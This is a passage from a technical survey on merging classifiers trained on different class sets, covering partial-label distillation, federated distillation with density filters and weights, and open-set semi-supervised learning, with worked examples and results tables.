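p_i(l) = q(l | true class in L_i) = q(l and true class in L_i) / q(true class in L_i)

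Any class l on the list is automatically in L_i, so the numerator is just q(l). The denominator is the total probability of the listed classes. This gives

p_i(l) = q(l) / Σ_{k in L_i} q(k)

A teacher's output is the full distribution restricted to the classes it knows and rescaled to add up to one. Rescaling divides the probabilities of those classes by the same number, so it preserves the ratios between them.

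Those ratios are enough to recover q when the lists overlap. Suppose teacher one gives an image 0.25 for cat and 0.75 for dog, and teacher two gives it 0.6 for dog and 0.4 for fox. Dog is then three times as likely as cat, and fox is two-thirds as likely as dog. If cat counts as 1, dog is 3 and fox is 2, and dividing by the total of 6 gives probabilities of 1/6 for cat, 1/2 for dog and 1/3 for fox. Cat and dog together have 2/3, and 1/6 divided by 2/3 is 0.25, which matches teacher one's value for cat.

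| | Cat | Dog | Fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher one | 0.25 | 0.75 | not listed |
| Teacher two | not listed | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Full distribution from the ratios | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Average with zeros for missing classes | 0.125 | 0.675 | 0.20 |

The last row is the target a student effectively learns from if missing classes count as zero. Dog gains at the expense of the other classes only because it is on both lists.

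The difference is larger when one teacher makes a confident mistake. Suppose that, for a clear photograph of a fox, teacher one gives 0.12 for cat and 0.88 for dog, while teacher two gives 0.02 for dog and 0.98 for fox. Averaging with zeros gives fox 0.49 and dog 0.45, which is nearly a tie. Using the ratios gives fox 0.977, dog 0.020 and cat 0.003. Teacher one's error does almost no harm here, because its output only affects how the small remaining probability is split between cat and dog.

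But the relation assumes that every teacher's ratios are right even for images of classes it has never seen. Suppose the photograph shows a cat. Teacher one gives it 0.99 for cat and 0.01 for dog. Teacher two has no cat class, and because the cat's face looks like a fox's, it gives 0.01 for dog and 0.99 for fox. Cat and fox are then each 99 times as likely as dog, so the full distribution gives each of them 0.497. Both of teacher two's classes are wrong here, and its training never taught it how to divide probability between them for a cat. As earlier sections explained, a network can be arbitrarily confident in such cases, so a single bad ratio can make the combined target badly wrong.

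With more teachers, the ratios rarely agree exactly, and there may be no q that satisfies them all. Vongkulbhisal and colleagues therefore look for the best compromise in two ways. The first is to minimise

J(q) = −Σ_i Σ_{l in L_i} p_i(l) log [q(l) / Σ_{k in L_i} q(k)]

which is the usual distillation loss except that it rescales q to each teacher's list before the comparison. Classes that a teacher lacks do not appear in its part of the sum, so nobody has to invent a value for them.

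The other approach arranges the outputs in a matrix with a row for each class and a column for each teacher, leaving gaps for the classes a teacher doesn't know. If the relation holds, each column is q multiplied by one number. In the first example these numbers are 1.5 and 1.2, because cat and dog have 2/3 of the total probability and dog and fox have 5/6. A standard fitting procedure finds the q and the multipliers that best reproduce the filled cells. It can also work with logits, where the columns differ by an added constant instead of a multiplier.

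### How well the merged student does

Vongkulbhisal and colleagues tested these methods on ImageNet and two scene datasets, LSUN and Places365. In each trial on ImageNet or Places365, they picked 20 to 50 classes and trained 10 to 20 teachers, each on 5 to 15 of those classes. LSUN has only ten classes, so they used 3 to 7 teachers with 2 to 5 classes each. The table gives the accuracy (%) of a VGG16 student on all the classes, averaged over 50 trials.

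| Targets for the student | ImageNet | LSUN | Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels on all the teachers' data | 72.1 | 66.6 | 55.3 |
| Zeros for missing classes | 55.4 | 53.1 | 43.9 |
| Zeros, then balancing | 66.3 | 63.4 | 52.8 |
| Relation, by minimising J | 69.1 | 64.8 | 54.8 |
| Relation, by fitting logits, then balancing | 69.4 | 65.5 | 55.4 |

The zeros lowered the student's accuracy by 11 to 17 points, and the relation recovered nearly all of it. Balancing, which weights each class in the loss by one over its average target across the transfer set, recovered about two-thirds of the lost accuracy on ImageNet by itself. This is probably because the zeros pull down the average targets of classes that few teachers know. With ten teachers, a class that only one teacher knows can never have an average target above 0.1, while a class that five know can reach 0.5. Balancing corrects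 most of this difference, and the relation then adds 2 to 3 points. When every teacher knew every class, all the methods gave similar results, and balancing lowered accuracy slightly.

The teachers all started from networks pretrained on ImageNet. In the ImageNet trials, their features had therefore already been used to recognise the classes missing from their lists, which may have made their ratios more sensible than those of a teacher that had never seen those classes. However, a large part of the transfer set belonged to none of the classes on any list, and the student still came close to the performance of supervised training.

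### Teachers with no class in common

The method depends on overlap. Suppose teacher two's list is fox and wolf instead, and it gives them 0.6 and 0.4, while teacher one still gives cat 0.25 and dog 0.75. If the first list has a share s of the total probability, the full distribution is

cat 0.25s, dog 0.75s, fox 0.6(1 − s), wolf 0.4(1 − s)

Every value of s between 0 and 1 reproduces both teachers' outputs exactly. When s is 0.9, dog is the most probable class at 0.675, and when s is 0.1, fox is the most probable at 0.54. In the earlier example, dog was on both lists, which fixed the scale of one relative to the other. A chain of overlapping lists, such as cat/dog, dog/fox and fox/wolf, can also fix the scales, as long as the shared classes have probabilities above zero. Vongkulbhisal and colleagues point out that the solution may not be unique without shared classes, and leave the exact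 conditions for uniqueness to later work.

Some researchers combine the teachers' scores (logits) into one list and pick the class with the highest. But adding a constant to all of a teacher's logits leaves its probabilities unchanged, so nothing in its training puts its logits on the same scale as another teacher's. *Knowledge Amalgamation from Heterogeneous Networks by Common Feature Learning* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2019) splits 120 dog breeds between two teachers. The teachers were 45.1% and 50.7% accurate on their own halves, but picking the highest combined score was only 37.9% accurate over all the breeds. A student that learned from the combined scores reached 48.3%.

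Luo and colleagues raised this to 53.8% by also matching features. Small extra networks map the teachers' and student's final features into a common space, and a loss penalizes the statistical difference between the student's mapped features and each teacher's. Another loss keeps enough information in the mapped features to rebuild the originals. The student did slightly better than one trained on the true labels, which reached 53.0%. On Caltech 101, a set of varied objects, the gain over stacked scores was only half a point, from 73.2% to 73.7%. Feature matching gives the student more to learn from, but the score targets are still the stacked ones, so it doesn't determine s.

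### Using uncertainty to find the right teacher

Li, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Model Uncertainty-Aware Knowledge Amalgamation for Pre-Trained Language Models*, estimate s directly. Their teachers were language models that sort texts by topic, and no two teachers had a class in common. They start from the same relation, where the one remaining unknown for each teacher is the probability that the text belongs to any class on its list. If a teacher is more uncertain about texts from outside its list, that uncertainty can be used in place of the unknown probability.

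Plain entropy turned out to be a poor guide. When they split the AG News collection of English news stories between two teachers, the teacher that could not be right often had an entropy close to zero, and the entropies of the right and wrong teachers overlapped heavily. They therefore used Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the same network several times with a random selection of its units switched off. Their reasoning is that a teacher fits the texts of its own classes firmly enough to give the same answer each time, while small disturbances change its answers to other texts. The method works as follows:

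1. Run each teacher 16 times with a dropout rate of 10%, and average its probabilities.
2. Compute the entropy u_i of the average and turn it into a confidence, c_i = 1 − u_i / log K_i, where K_i is the number of classes on the teacher's list.
3. Give each teacher a share w_i = exp(c_i / 0.2) / Σ_j exp(c_j / 0.2), multiply its probabilities by that share, and put the results together as the student's target. A "hard" version gives the whole share to the most confident teacher.
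4. Multiply the text's weight in the student's loss by the gap between the two highest confidences.

If two teachers have confidences of 0.9 and 0.5, their shares are 0.88 and 0.12, and the text has a weight of 0.4. If the confidences are 0.90 and 0.86, the weight is only 0.04, so the text has little influence on the student.

The table compares the students' accuracy, in per cent, on AG News, on the Chinese collection THUCNews, and on average over these and two other collections.

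| Targets for the student | AG News | THUCNews | Average of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 94.6 | 97.8 | 93.1 |
| Stacked scores | 63.1 | 94.9 | 77.2 |
| Relation alone, with s left open | 78.8 | 92.1 | 82.2 |
| Most confident teacher, with dropout | 87.0 | 97.2 | 87.9 |
| Most confident teacher, without dropout | 65.1 | 97.0 | not reported |

Without the repeated dropout runs, accuracy fell by 22 points on AG News, to nearly the level of stacked scores, but hardly changed on THUCNews. Li, Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to the teachers' overconfidence. On texts outside the teachers' class lists, a measure of overconfidence averaged 45.4 for the AG News teachers and 19.5 for the THUCNews teachers. Dropout therefore helps most with overconfident teachers, and plain entropy can be adequate for others. The version with shares depended less on dropout than the hard version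 did, and its accuracy on AG News fell only to 74.2% without it.

On THUCNews, the advantage over stacked scores was greatest with four teachers, three that knew two topics each and one that knew four. The student's accuracy was 76.5% with stacked scores and 93.4% with the hard version. Li, Lin and colleagues suggest that a teacher with more classes tends to produce a wider range of logits, so its scores are too often the highest in a stacked list. Unequal class counts cannot be the only cause, though, because the gap was still nearly 8 points with five teachers that knew two topics each.

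The entropy of the averaged prediction still mixes the two kinds of uncertainty. A story that could belong to either of the right teacher's topics also raises that teacher's entropy, and the method may then choose the wrong teacher. On THUCNews, many errors involved topics that even a model trained on all the labels confused, such as stories about property that resembled finance or politics. Technology and finance stories also caused more errors than most, although that model rarely misclassified them, and Li, Lin and colleagues have no explanation for this.

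The shares always add up to one, so a story about a topic on neither teacher's list would still receive a full-strength target, unless the teachers were equally confident, in which case its weight would be zero. The experiments included no such stories, because each text's true topic was on at least one teacher's list.

### Clients that teach one another

Federated distillation repeats this kind of merging over several rounds. Several clients, such as hospitals, hold private labelled data, and all have access to the same unlabelled transfer set. In each round, every client trains on its own data, labels the transfer set and sends its predictions to a server. The server combines the predictions and sends the result back for every client to train on, so each client is both a teacher and a student. Predictions usually take up far less space than network weights, and the clients can use different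 architectures.

These clients usually have an output for every class from the start, including classes missing from their own data. Training on that private data can only lower the outputs for the missing classes, because those classes are never the correct answer. The clients' own predictions therefore contain the zeros that Vongkulbhisal and colleagues warned about, and a plain average over all clients counts those zeros as evidence.

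*Selective Knowledge Sharing for Privacy-Preserving Federated Distillation without A Good Teacher* (Shao, Wu and Zhang, 2023) presents Selective-FD, a method in which clients withhold some of their predictions. When a lone teacher rejects an image, the student learns nothing from it, but in a group another client may be able to classify it. Selective-FD has one filter at each client and another at the server.

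The client's filter ignores the classifier's confidence and asks how common images like this one are in the client's private data. It estimates the density ratio

w(x) = p(x) / u(x)

where p is the density of the client's data and u is a uniform density over all possible inputs. To see how this works with a single feature, suppose that inputs range from 0 to 10 and that a client's dogs lie evenly between 4 and 6. The uniform density is 0.1 and the dogs' density is 0.5, so the ratio is 5 between 4 and 6 and zero elsewhere. The client withholds its answer for a fox at 7. It still labels a fox at 5, because that fox looks exactly like its dogs.

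With real images nobody knows p, so the client fits a flexible function w to samples. It minimises

½ × (mean of w(x)² over uniform samples) − (mean of w(x) over private samples)

plus a penalty for functions that are too complicated. At a point where the densities are u and p, the two main terms contribute ½uw² − pw. This is smallest when uw = p, so the best w is the density ratio itself, and the client never has to estimate either density separately.

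Each client sets its threshold using a reserved part of its own data. In one set of tests, Shao and colleagues set it at the 25th percentile of the ratios for the reserved images, and a client withheld its answer for any image with a lower ratio. At this setting, a client also withholds answers for about a quarter of the images from classes it was trained on. A lower threshold lets more wrong labels through, while a higher one leaves too few shared images with any answer.

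### The server's filter

The server averages the predictions it receives and discards the average if it is too ambiguous. Shao and colleagues describe this as removing predictions with high entropy, but their rule is simpler and is equivalent to a threshold on the MSP of the average. It adds up the absolute differences between the averaged probabilities and a prediction that gives the top class probability 1. If the top class has averaged probability m, it contributes 1 − m and the other classes together contribute another 1 − m, so the total is 2(1 − m). Requiring this total to be at most τ is the same as requiring m to be at least 1 − τ/2.

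Suppose three clients label a fox "dog", "dog" and "fox". The average gives dog a probability of 0.67. A limit of 0.5 requires a top probability of at least 0.75, so the server removes the image. If only the two clients that answered "dog" had replied, the average would have given dog a probability of 1, and the wrong label would have passed. The server can detect disagreement but not a mistake shared by every client that replies, so the client's filter matters more than the server's when classes are missing.

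### One class per client

Shao and colleagues tested Selective-FD with ten clients on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. In the hardest setting, each client had images of only one class. Clients shared either hard labels, meaning only the top class, or soft labels. The table shows the clients' average accuracy (%) on all ten classes with Selective-FD and with the best of the five other methods.

| Test | Hard labels: best other method | Hard labels: Selective-FD | Soft labels: best other method | Soft labels: Selective-FD |
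|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 19.72 | 85.92 | 88.71 | 94.68 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 17.54 | 73.41 | 64.63 | 75.31 |
| CIFAR-10 | 11.83 | 80.22 | 15.78 | 80.98 |

On CIFAR-10 with hard labels, the other methods barely improved on guessing, which gives 10% accuracy. This is expected, because a client trained only on aeroplanes soon learns to answer "aeroplane" to everything. Ten such clients, one for each class, therefore give every class one vote, whatever the image shows. With Selective-FD, the aeroplane client answers only when an image resembles its own data. At the start, nearly all the information about an image's class therefore comes from which clients answer, so the density estimates do most of the classifying. Selective-FD's 80% accuracy is strong evidence for the density filter, but weaker evidence about the quality of the clients as teachers.

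Selective-FD's lead shrinks quickly in milder conditions. On MNIST, the best other method reached 88.71% with soft labels, which preserve small differences in probability. On CIFAR-10 with two classes per client and hard labels, Selective-FD reached 81.06% and the best other method reached 62.14%. With soft labels, they reached 85.38% and 84.31%. When all the clients had all the classes, one of the other methods was slightly ahead.

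A test on chest X-rays is closer to the intended use. Four clients, representing hospitals, each had one or two of three classes: healthy patients, patients with COVID-19 and patients with other lung infections. Selective-FD was more accurate than the best other method, by 19.4 percentage points with hard labels and 4.0 with soft labels. Some of the other methods did worse than clients that trained alone, so exchanging predictions can lower accuracy when nobody checks which clients are competent to make them.

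Shao and colleagues also replaced the density ratio with the classifier's confidence and then with an energy score, again with one class per client and hard labels. They measured how well each score detected a client's wrong predictions. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, confidence and energy had AUROCs only slightly above 0.5, while the density ratio's was much higher, and the accuracy of the trained clients showed the same pattern. They attribute the poor results to overconfidence. The setting also makes this failure almost inevitable, because training on a single class does not teach a network to distinguish classes or to lower its confidence on unfamiliar ones. MSP did far better in Hendrycks and Gimpel's tests of a digit classifier that had learned all ten digits. The ablation therefore supports using a separate density estimate for clients with very few classes, but it is weak evidence against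 confidence scores for teachers that know more classes.

The density estimate also requires a lot of computation, which grows with the square of the number of samples. Shao and colleagues concede that outlier detectors requiring less computation have performed about as well in open-set research, though without theoretical guarantees.

### Weighting clients by density

A filter must either keep or drop a client's answer. Kovalchuk, Son and colleagues (2025), in *Who to Trust?*, instead give every client a weight for each image, which depends on how typical the image is for that client. Each client fits a mixture of bell curves, one for each class in its data, to the logits that its network produces for familiar images. For a new image x with logits z_i(x), the client's log-likelihood is

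ℓ_i(x) = log [(1/K_i) Σ_k N(z_i(x); μ_ik, σ²_ik)]

where N is the height of the curve for class k, with mean μ_ik and variance σ²_ik, and K_i is the number of classes in the client's data. A high value means that the logits look like those of familiar images. The server then computes

w_i(x) = exp(τ ℓ_i(x)) / Σ_j exp(τ ℓ_j(x))

and uses the weights to average the clients' probabilities. Here τ is a temperature that multiplies instead of dividing, so a higher value makes the weights more unequal. At 1 the weights are proportional to the likelihoods, and at 0 they are all the same. Kovalchuk and colleagues call the version with τ = 1 uncertainty-weighted averaging, and they also test a smoothed version with τ = 0.25.

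Suppose two clients classify an image of a fox. The first was trained on foxes, assigns the image a log-likelihood of −2 and gives fox a probability of 0.9. The second was not trained on foxes, assigns the image a log-likelihood of −6 and gives dog a probability of 1. The last column of the table is the sum of the squared weights, which measures how concentrated the weights are.

| τ | Weights | Combined probability of fox | Sum of squared weights |
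|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 and 0.02 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| 0.25 | 0.73 and 0.27 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| 0 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

The highest temperature is clearly best here, because one client is ignorant and the other is not. If both knew foxes, their errors would partly cancel in an equal average, and unequal weights would waste some of that benefit. Kovalchuk and colleagues express the trade-off as an upper limit on the average squared error of the combined prediction:

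error ≤ B² + σ² [ρ + (1 − ρ)χ]

B² is the bias, the systematic error that remains after weighting. σ² is an upper limit on the random variation in each client's error, ρ is an upper limit on the correlation between different clients' errors, and χ is the average sum of squared weights. With 20 clients, χ is 0.05 if all have equal weights, 0.25 if four share the weight equally, and 1 if one client has it all. If the clients' random errors are uncorrelated, the second term is σ²/20, σ²/4 or σ² in these three cases. Equal weights always minimize this term, so unequal weights are worthwhile only if they reduce B² by more than they increase the term. The formula gives only an upper limit, so it can't show which rule is better in a given case.

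The experiments used 20 clients. When each knows two of CIFAR-10's ten classes, a given class is familiar to about four clients on average, and the other 16 can only mislead. When each knows nine, only about two clients lack the class, so there is little bias to remove. The accuracies, in per cent, follow this pattern:

| Test | Classes per client | Equal weights | τ = 1 | τ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
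| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 21.70 | 39.51 | 38.33 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 65.33 | 68.96 | 71.38 |
| CIFAR-10 | 9 | 75.42 | 73.16 | 74.98 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20 | 52.73 | 59.82 | 60.85 |
| CIFAR-100 | 50 | 66.79 | 64.91 | 66.20 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70 | 69.07 | 66.76 | 67.90 |
| CIFAR-100 | 90 | 69.43 | 67.67 | 68.35 |

With two classes per client, weighting nearly doubled accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 39.51%, still far below the 80.84% of a reference model trained on all ten classes. On Yahoo Answers questions, also with two classes per client, the smoothed version raised accuracy from 49.6% to 56.7%.

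On CIFAR-100, plain averaging was ahead whenever clients knew 50 or more of the 100 classes, although Kovalchuk and colleagues state that their methods match it when the clients' data are similar. Its lead over the smoothed version was within the variation between runs at 50 classes, but at 70 and 90 it was more than a point, well outside that variation. The unsmoothed version trailed by 1.8 to 2.3 points. This fits the error bound, because concentrated weights raise the bound and here there was little bias for them to reduce. Plain averaging is probably the better choice when the clients are known to share most of their classes.

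### What the density weights compare

Another weakness of the weights, which the bound does not cover, is that each client measures density in the space of its own logits, and those spaces can differ in scale. If two clients were identical except that one's logits were half as large, that client's density would be 2¹⁰ times as high with ten classes, and its log-likelihood would be higher by about 6.9. At τ = 1 it would receive nearly all the weight despite knowing no more than the other client. Kovalchuk and colleagues noticed that the weights were often extremely concentrated in the early rounds and suspected that the clients had overfitted their private data. Differences in scale could have the same effect. In either case, a lower τ spreads the weight more evenly.

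The effect of overfitting on the densities also depends on which images the clients use to fit them. The main text of *Who to Trust?* describes these images as a fifth of each client's private data, held out of training, while the appendix describes them as altered copies of the private data. A density fitted to training images would tend to be too narrow, because a network's logits are usually more extreme for images it has trained on.

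The weights also measure only relative familiarity. They add up to one for every image, so if no client knows foxes, the client with the least unusual logits still determines most of the target. Selective-FD uses an absolute threshold, so all the clients can withhold their answers. Kovalchuk and colleagues assume that some client knows each class in the shared set, as Li, Lin and colleagues did for their texts. A relative measure is enough if that assumption holds, but it is unlikely to hold for a collection of unlabelled photographs from the internet.

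### Choosing the shared inputs

All these methods decide whose answers to use for a given input. *Out-of-Distribution Federated Distillation with Domain-Aware Proxy* (Xiao and Liu, 2026) chooses the inputs instead. Its clients classify the sentiment of Amazon reviews, and each has reviews of one kind of product, such as car parts or baby goods. Each client averages the features of its own reviews and selects the 25,000 shared reviews whose features point in the direction most similar to that average. The server selects another 35,000 that are close to the average of the whole shared set. The clients and the server then use every review that at least one of them selected.

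On reviews of products that no client had trained on, the server's model reached an F1 score of 82.9 after selection, compared with 81.4 when it used the whole shared set. The amount of communication is proportional to the number of shared reviews and fell by only 1.7%, so nearly all the reviews remained. Removing so few seems unlikely to account for the whole gain. Stricter selection, with 15,000 reviews for each client and for the server, lowered the score slightly to 82.6. When a language model had written the shared reviews, the same change lowered it from 80.6 to 77.5. Xiao and Liu think strict selection discards difficult examples near the boundary between classes, which are useful to the student.

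The clients all use the same sentiment labels, so the experiment tests unfamiliar products, not unknown classes. A car-parts client can judge a pram review correctly because praise and complaints sound much the same for both products. The method does not help a cat-and-dog client in the same way. If the wildlife park selects a fox photograph for the shared set, the cat-and-dog client labels it too. The server would still need a density filter or weights to discount that label.

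## Unlabelled data that contain classes the teacher does not know

Semi-supervised learning trains a network on both labelled and unlabelled data, such as a few labelled photographs of cats and dogs and thousands of unlabelled ones. Unlike the methods for combining teachers, it does not start with several trained models. In a common form, the network labels the unlabelled photographs itself and then trains on those labels, so teacher and student are the same model. If some of these photographs show foxes, the network may label them as cats or dogs, and there is no second teacher whose labels could be compared with its own.

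### How an unknown class gets a pseudo-label

Saito, Kim and Saenko (2021), in *OpenMatch*, examined what unknown classes do to FixMatch, a standard method that Sohn and colleagues had published the year before. FixMatch treats each unlabelled image as follows:

1. Alter the image lightly, for example by cropping it, and compute the class probabilities.
2. If the top probability is at least τ, usually 0.95, take that class as the pseudo-label. Otherwise skip the image for now.
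3. Alter the same image heavily and train the network to give the pseudo-label for the result.

For a batch of B unlabelled images, the loss is

(1/B) Σ 1[max p(u) ≥ τ] × (−log p_ŷ(u′))

where u is the lightly altered image, u′ is the heavily altered one, ŷ is the top class for u, and the bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose an image of a fox starts with logits of 3 for dog and 1 for cat. Its MSP is 0.88, so FixMatch skips it. To pass the 0.95 threshold, its dog logit must exceed its cat logit by log(0.95/0.05), or 2.94. Training on labelled dogs and on clear unlabelled ones tends to enlarge the logits, so a few epochs later the fox may get 4 and 1, for an MSP of 0.953. Its target is then "dog" with probability 1. If the heavily altered copy of the image gets 0.80 for dog, the loss is 0.22, and the update raises the dog logit and lowers the cat logit. Red fur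 and a narrow muzzle now count as evidence for "dog", so other foxes are more likely to pass the threshold in the next round. The threshold checks only confidence, whereas a density filter would also check whether the fox resembles the training images.

### When unlabelled data do harm

In *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms*, Oliver, Odena and colleagues (2018) tested such mixtures on CIFAR-10. Only the six animal classes had labels. The unlabelled images came from four classes, and the researchers varied how many of these were outside the labelled six. When the mismatch was large, adding the unlabelled images could make the classifier worse than training on the labelled images alone. In *SSB*, Fan, Kukleva and colleagues (2023) credit this work with first showing the problem.

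Experiments of this type often change two things at once. In a later version that Fan and colleagues also use, the unlabelled set always has 20,000 images, so raising the share of unknown classes from 30% to 60% cuts the number of known-class images from 14,000 to 8,000. The accuracy of their method fell from 92.5% to 90.6% with this change, and some of that loss may come from having fewer known-class images.

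In *C-Score*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) used four labelled images per CIFAR-10 class and an unlabelled pool of 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. They kept these images fixed and added up to 50,000 images from elsewhere to the pool. The table shows percentage accuracy on the known classes when half the pool came from elsewhere. FlexMatch is a variant of FixMatch with a separate, changing threshold for each class.

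| Added images | FixMatch | FlexMatch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3 | 79.2 |
| CIFAR-100 (near OOD) | 62.5 | 64.3 |
| STL-10 (near OOD) | 63.4 | 68.4 |
| House numbers (far OOD) | 70.5 | 69.4 |
| Handwritten digits (far OOD) | 67.8 | 70.5 |
| Random noise (far OOD) | 69.0 | 71.0 |

FixMatch lost 8 to 9 points when the unlabelled data contained near OOD images. With far OOD images, it lost 1 to 3.5 points, which is within the variation between the five runs. Chen and colleagues conclude that the confidence threshold often suppresses far OOD images, but FlexMatch lost 8 to 10 points even with images of digits, house numbers and noise.

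The fixed pool does not fully remove the confound. Every run had the same number of training steps, each using 448 unlabelled images. If the researchers drew those images evenly from the enlarged pool, the network trained on known-class images only half as often at the highest level of contamination. This would affect every source equally, so the gap between near and far sources is better evidence than the size of any single drop. STL-10 is also a doubtful example of unknown classes, because it contains cats, dogs, ships and most of the other CIFAR-10 classes. The CIFAR-100 result is more relevant to foxes among pets.

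### One detector for each class

OpenMatch tries to remove images of unknown classes before FixMatch can label them. It adds a one-against-all detector for each known class to the ordinary classifier. The dog detector, for example, outputs the probability that an image shows a dog and the probability that it does not. Softmax probabilities must add up to one across the known classes, but the probabilities that the detectors give their own classes do not have to, so the cat and dog detectors can both reject a fox.

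For a labelled image of class y, the detectors' loss is

−log p_y(in) − min_{i≠y} log p_i(out)

where p_i(in) and p_i(out) are the two outputs of detector i. The second term uses only the detector that comes closest to a false acceptance. Suppose the image shows a dog, the dog detector accepts it with a probability of 0.9, the cat detector rejects it with 0.6 and the rabbit detector with 0.95. The loss is 0.11 for the dog detector plus 0.51 for the cat detector, and the rabbit detector contributes nothing. This concentrates training on the boundary between a class and its closest rival.

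OpenMatch applies only the detector for the classifier's top class to each unlabelled image. It rejects the image if that detector's p(in) is below 0.5.

The labelled images contain no foxes, so two further losses train the detectors on the unlabelled images. One minimises the entropy of each detector's two outputs. If the dog detector gives a fox a p(in) of 0.3, its entropy is 0.61, and lowering it to 0.33 moves p(in) to 0.1. The detectors can become certain that the fox is neither a dog nor a cat, whereas minimising the classifier's entropy, as some methods do after deployment, could only push the fox towards "dog" or "cat". But if the dog detector's p(in) starts at 0.7, minimising its entropy also pushes the fox towards "dog".

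OpenMatch's other loss trains the detectors to give consistent outputs for two random crops of the same unlabelled image. It sums the squared differences between the outputs for the two crops. If the dog detector's p(in) is 0.3 for one crop and 0.7 for the other, p(in) and p(out) each differ by 0.4, so the detector adds 2 × 0.4² = 0.32 to the loss. Training brings the two values together without requiring either to be right. Saito and colleagues argue that this suits unknown classes because they have no labelled examples nearby to make a firm label trustworthy.

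The ablation supports them. With 400 labels per class on CIFAR-10 and no FixMatch step, the consistency loss raised AUROC from 75.8% to 96.8%. Training on labels alone gave 76.8%, so minimising the detectors' entropy seems not to have helped by itself. Applying the consistency loss to the classifier instead of the detectors gave 88.5%.

After ten epochs, OpenMatch starts applying FixMatch to the images that its detectors accept, and it repeats the selection after every epoch. The table gives results for CIFAR-10 and for 30 ImageNet classes. For CIFAR-10, the six animal classes were known, the four vehicle classes were unknown, and there were 100 labels per class. For ImageNet, 20 of the 30 classes were known, and 10% of the images had labels. MTC, an earlier method, also filters out suspected unknowns.

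| Method | CIFAR-10: error (%) | CIFAR-10: AUROC (%) | ImageNet-30: error (%) | ImageNet-30: AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled images only | 30.5 | 64.7 | 20.9 | 80.3 |
| FixMatch | 29.8 | 60.4 | 12.9 | 88.6 |
| MTC | 13.7 | 98.2 | 13.6 | 93.8 |
| OpenMatch | 7.1 | 99.7 | 10.4 | 96.4 |

On CIFAR-10, the unlabelled images barely improved FixMatch's accuracy and made it worse at detecting unknown classes. On ImageNet-30 it improved on both measures, perhaps because the labelled images alone already separated the unknown classes fairly well. An AUROC of 99.7% is less impressive than it looks, since a ship is easy to tell from a cat. Saito and colleagues acknowledge that OpenMatch can have difficulty with unknown classes that look like known ones, so a fox would be harder to detect than a ship.

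### Keeping the unknown images

Fan and colleagues think filtering discards too much. Their method, SSB (Simple but Strong Baseline), keeps the one-against-all detectors but doesn't use them to choose training images. The classifier trains on every unlabelled image whose MSP reaches 0.95, whether or not it belongs to a known class.

They compared the two policies on the same CIFAR-10 animals and vehicles with 25 labels per class. With so few labels, OpenMatch's rule accepted only 0.29% of the unlabelled images, and accuracy was 47.2%. Loosening the rule until it accepted about as many known-class images as SSB raised accuracy to 86.5%. SSB reached 91.7% and trained on 94% of the unlabelled images. Only 58% of the images it used belonged to known classes. Vehicles made up about 40% of the unlabelled set, so nearly every vehicle must have passed the threshold with an animal label.

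These wrong labels seem to have helped. When Fan and colleagues used the true classes to remove every vehicle, accuracy fell to 88.3%. They argue that confidently labelled unknown images act as natural variations on the known classes. In a test on CIFAR-100, the unknown images that the network labelled "sea" had the sea in the background. It may also matter that vehicles look so different from animals. The boundary between cats and dogs may be more likely to move if every fox is labelled a dog than if every ship is labelled a bird. The CIFAR-100 images that harmed FixMatch in Chen and colleagues' tests include many animals similar to the known ones, and the classifier there started with only four labels per class.

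Plain FixMatch was as accurate as SSB in these tests, at 91.9% with 25 labels per class. With 50 labels per class its error was 8.7%, whereas Saito and colleagues had reported 29.8% with twice as many labels, the same split and the same type of network. Their FixMatch baseline was probably poorly trained, so their CIFAR-10 results are weak evidence that unlabelled vehicle images greatly reduce FixMatch's accuracy.

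SSB's main advantage over FixMatch is in rejecting unknown classes. If the classifier learns to label ships as birds, it mixes the features of the two, and detectors that share those features can no longer separate them. SSB therefore gives the classifier and the detectors separate small networks on top of the shared features. These networks raised the AUROC from 63.5% to 94.8%. A single extra network shared by the classifier and the detectors gave only 63.9%, so the additional parameters do not explain the gain.

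SSB also trains each detector on unlabelled images that it confidently rejects. If the horse detector gives an image a p(in) below 0.01, the image becomes a negative example for "horse", with a loss of −log(1 − p(in)). These labels are more often right because ruling out a class is easier than identifying the correct one. They raised AUROC from 90.0% to 94.8%, while ordinary pseudo-labels for the detectors did not help. A fox that gets 0.3 from the dog detector can become a negative example for "horse", but its score is too high for it to become one for "dog", where it is most needed.

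### Unknown classes absent from the unlabelled data

An open-set detector trained on thousands of unlabelled vehicles may learn to recognise vehicles in particular, so it could score well on a test with vehicles and still accept other new classes as known when in use. Fan and colleagues therefore test two groups of unknown classes separately. "Seen" unknown classes appear without labels in the training data, while "unseen" ones appear only at test time and come from other collections, such as house numbers and scenes. The table gives AUROCs, in per cent, with 50 labels per class. FixMatch has no detectors, so its figures use MSP.

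| Method | CIFAR-10: seen | CIFAR-10: unseen | CIFAR-100 (55 known classes): seen | CIFAR-100 (55 known classes): unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FixMatch | 39.4 | 88.1 | 55.8 | 76.3 |
| OpenMatch | 99.4 | 92.4 | 87.0 | 78.7 |
| SSB | 99.6 | 95.7 | 90.6 | 81.2 |

FixMatch's 39.4% is worse than guessing. A random vehicle had a higher MSP than a random animal about 61% of the time, because the network had learned to label vehicles as animals with near certainty. Its confidence still separated known classes fairly well from unknown classes absent from training. FixMatch thus made confidence useless for detecting the unknown classes in its unlabelled data, while accuracy on the known classes stayed above 91%.

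OpenMatch and SSB have the opposite weakness and do better on seen unknown classes than on unseen ones. On CIFAR-100 with 80 known classes and 25 labels per class, SSB's AUROC was 90.3% for seen unknown classes and 73.2% for unseen ones. Fan and colleagues describe this gap as overfitting and offer no remedy. The gap may be larger for new classes in general, because the unseen images come from other collections and a difference in style could make them easier to detect.

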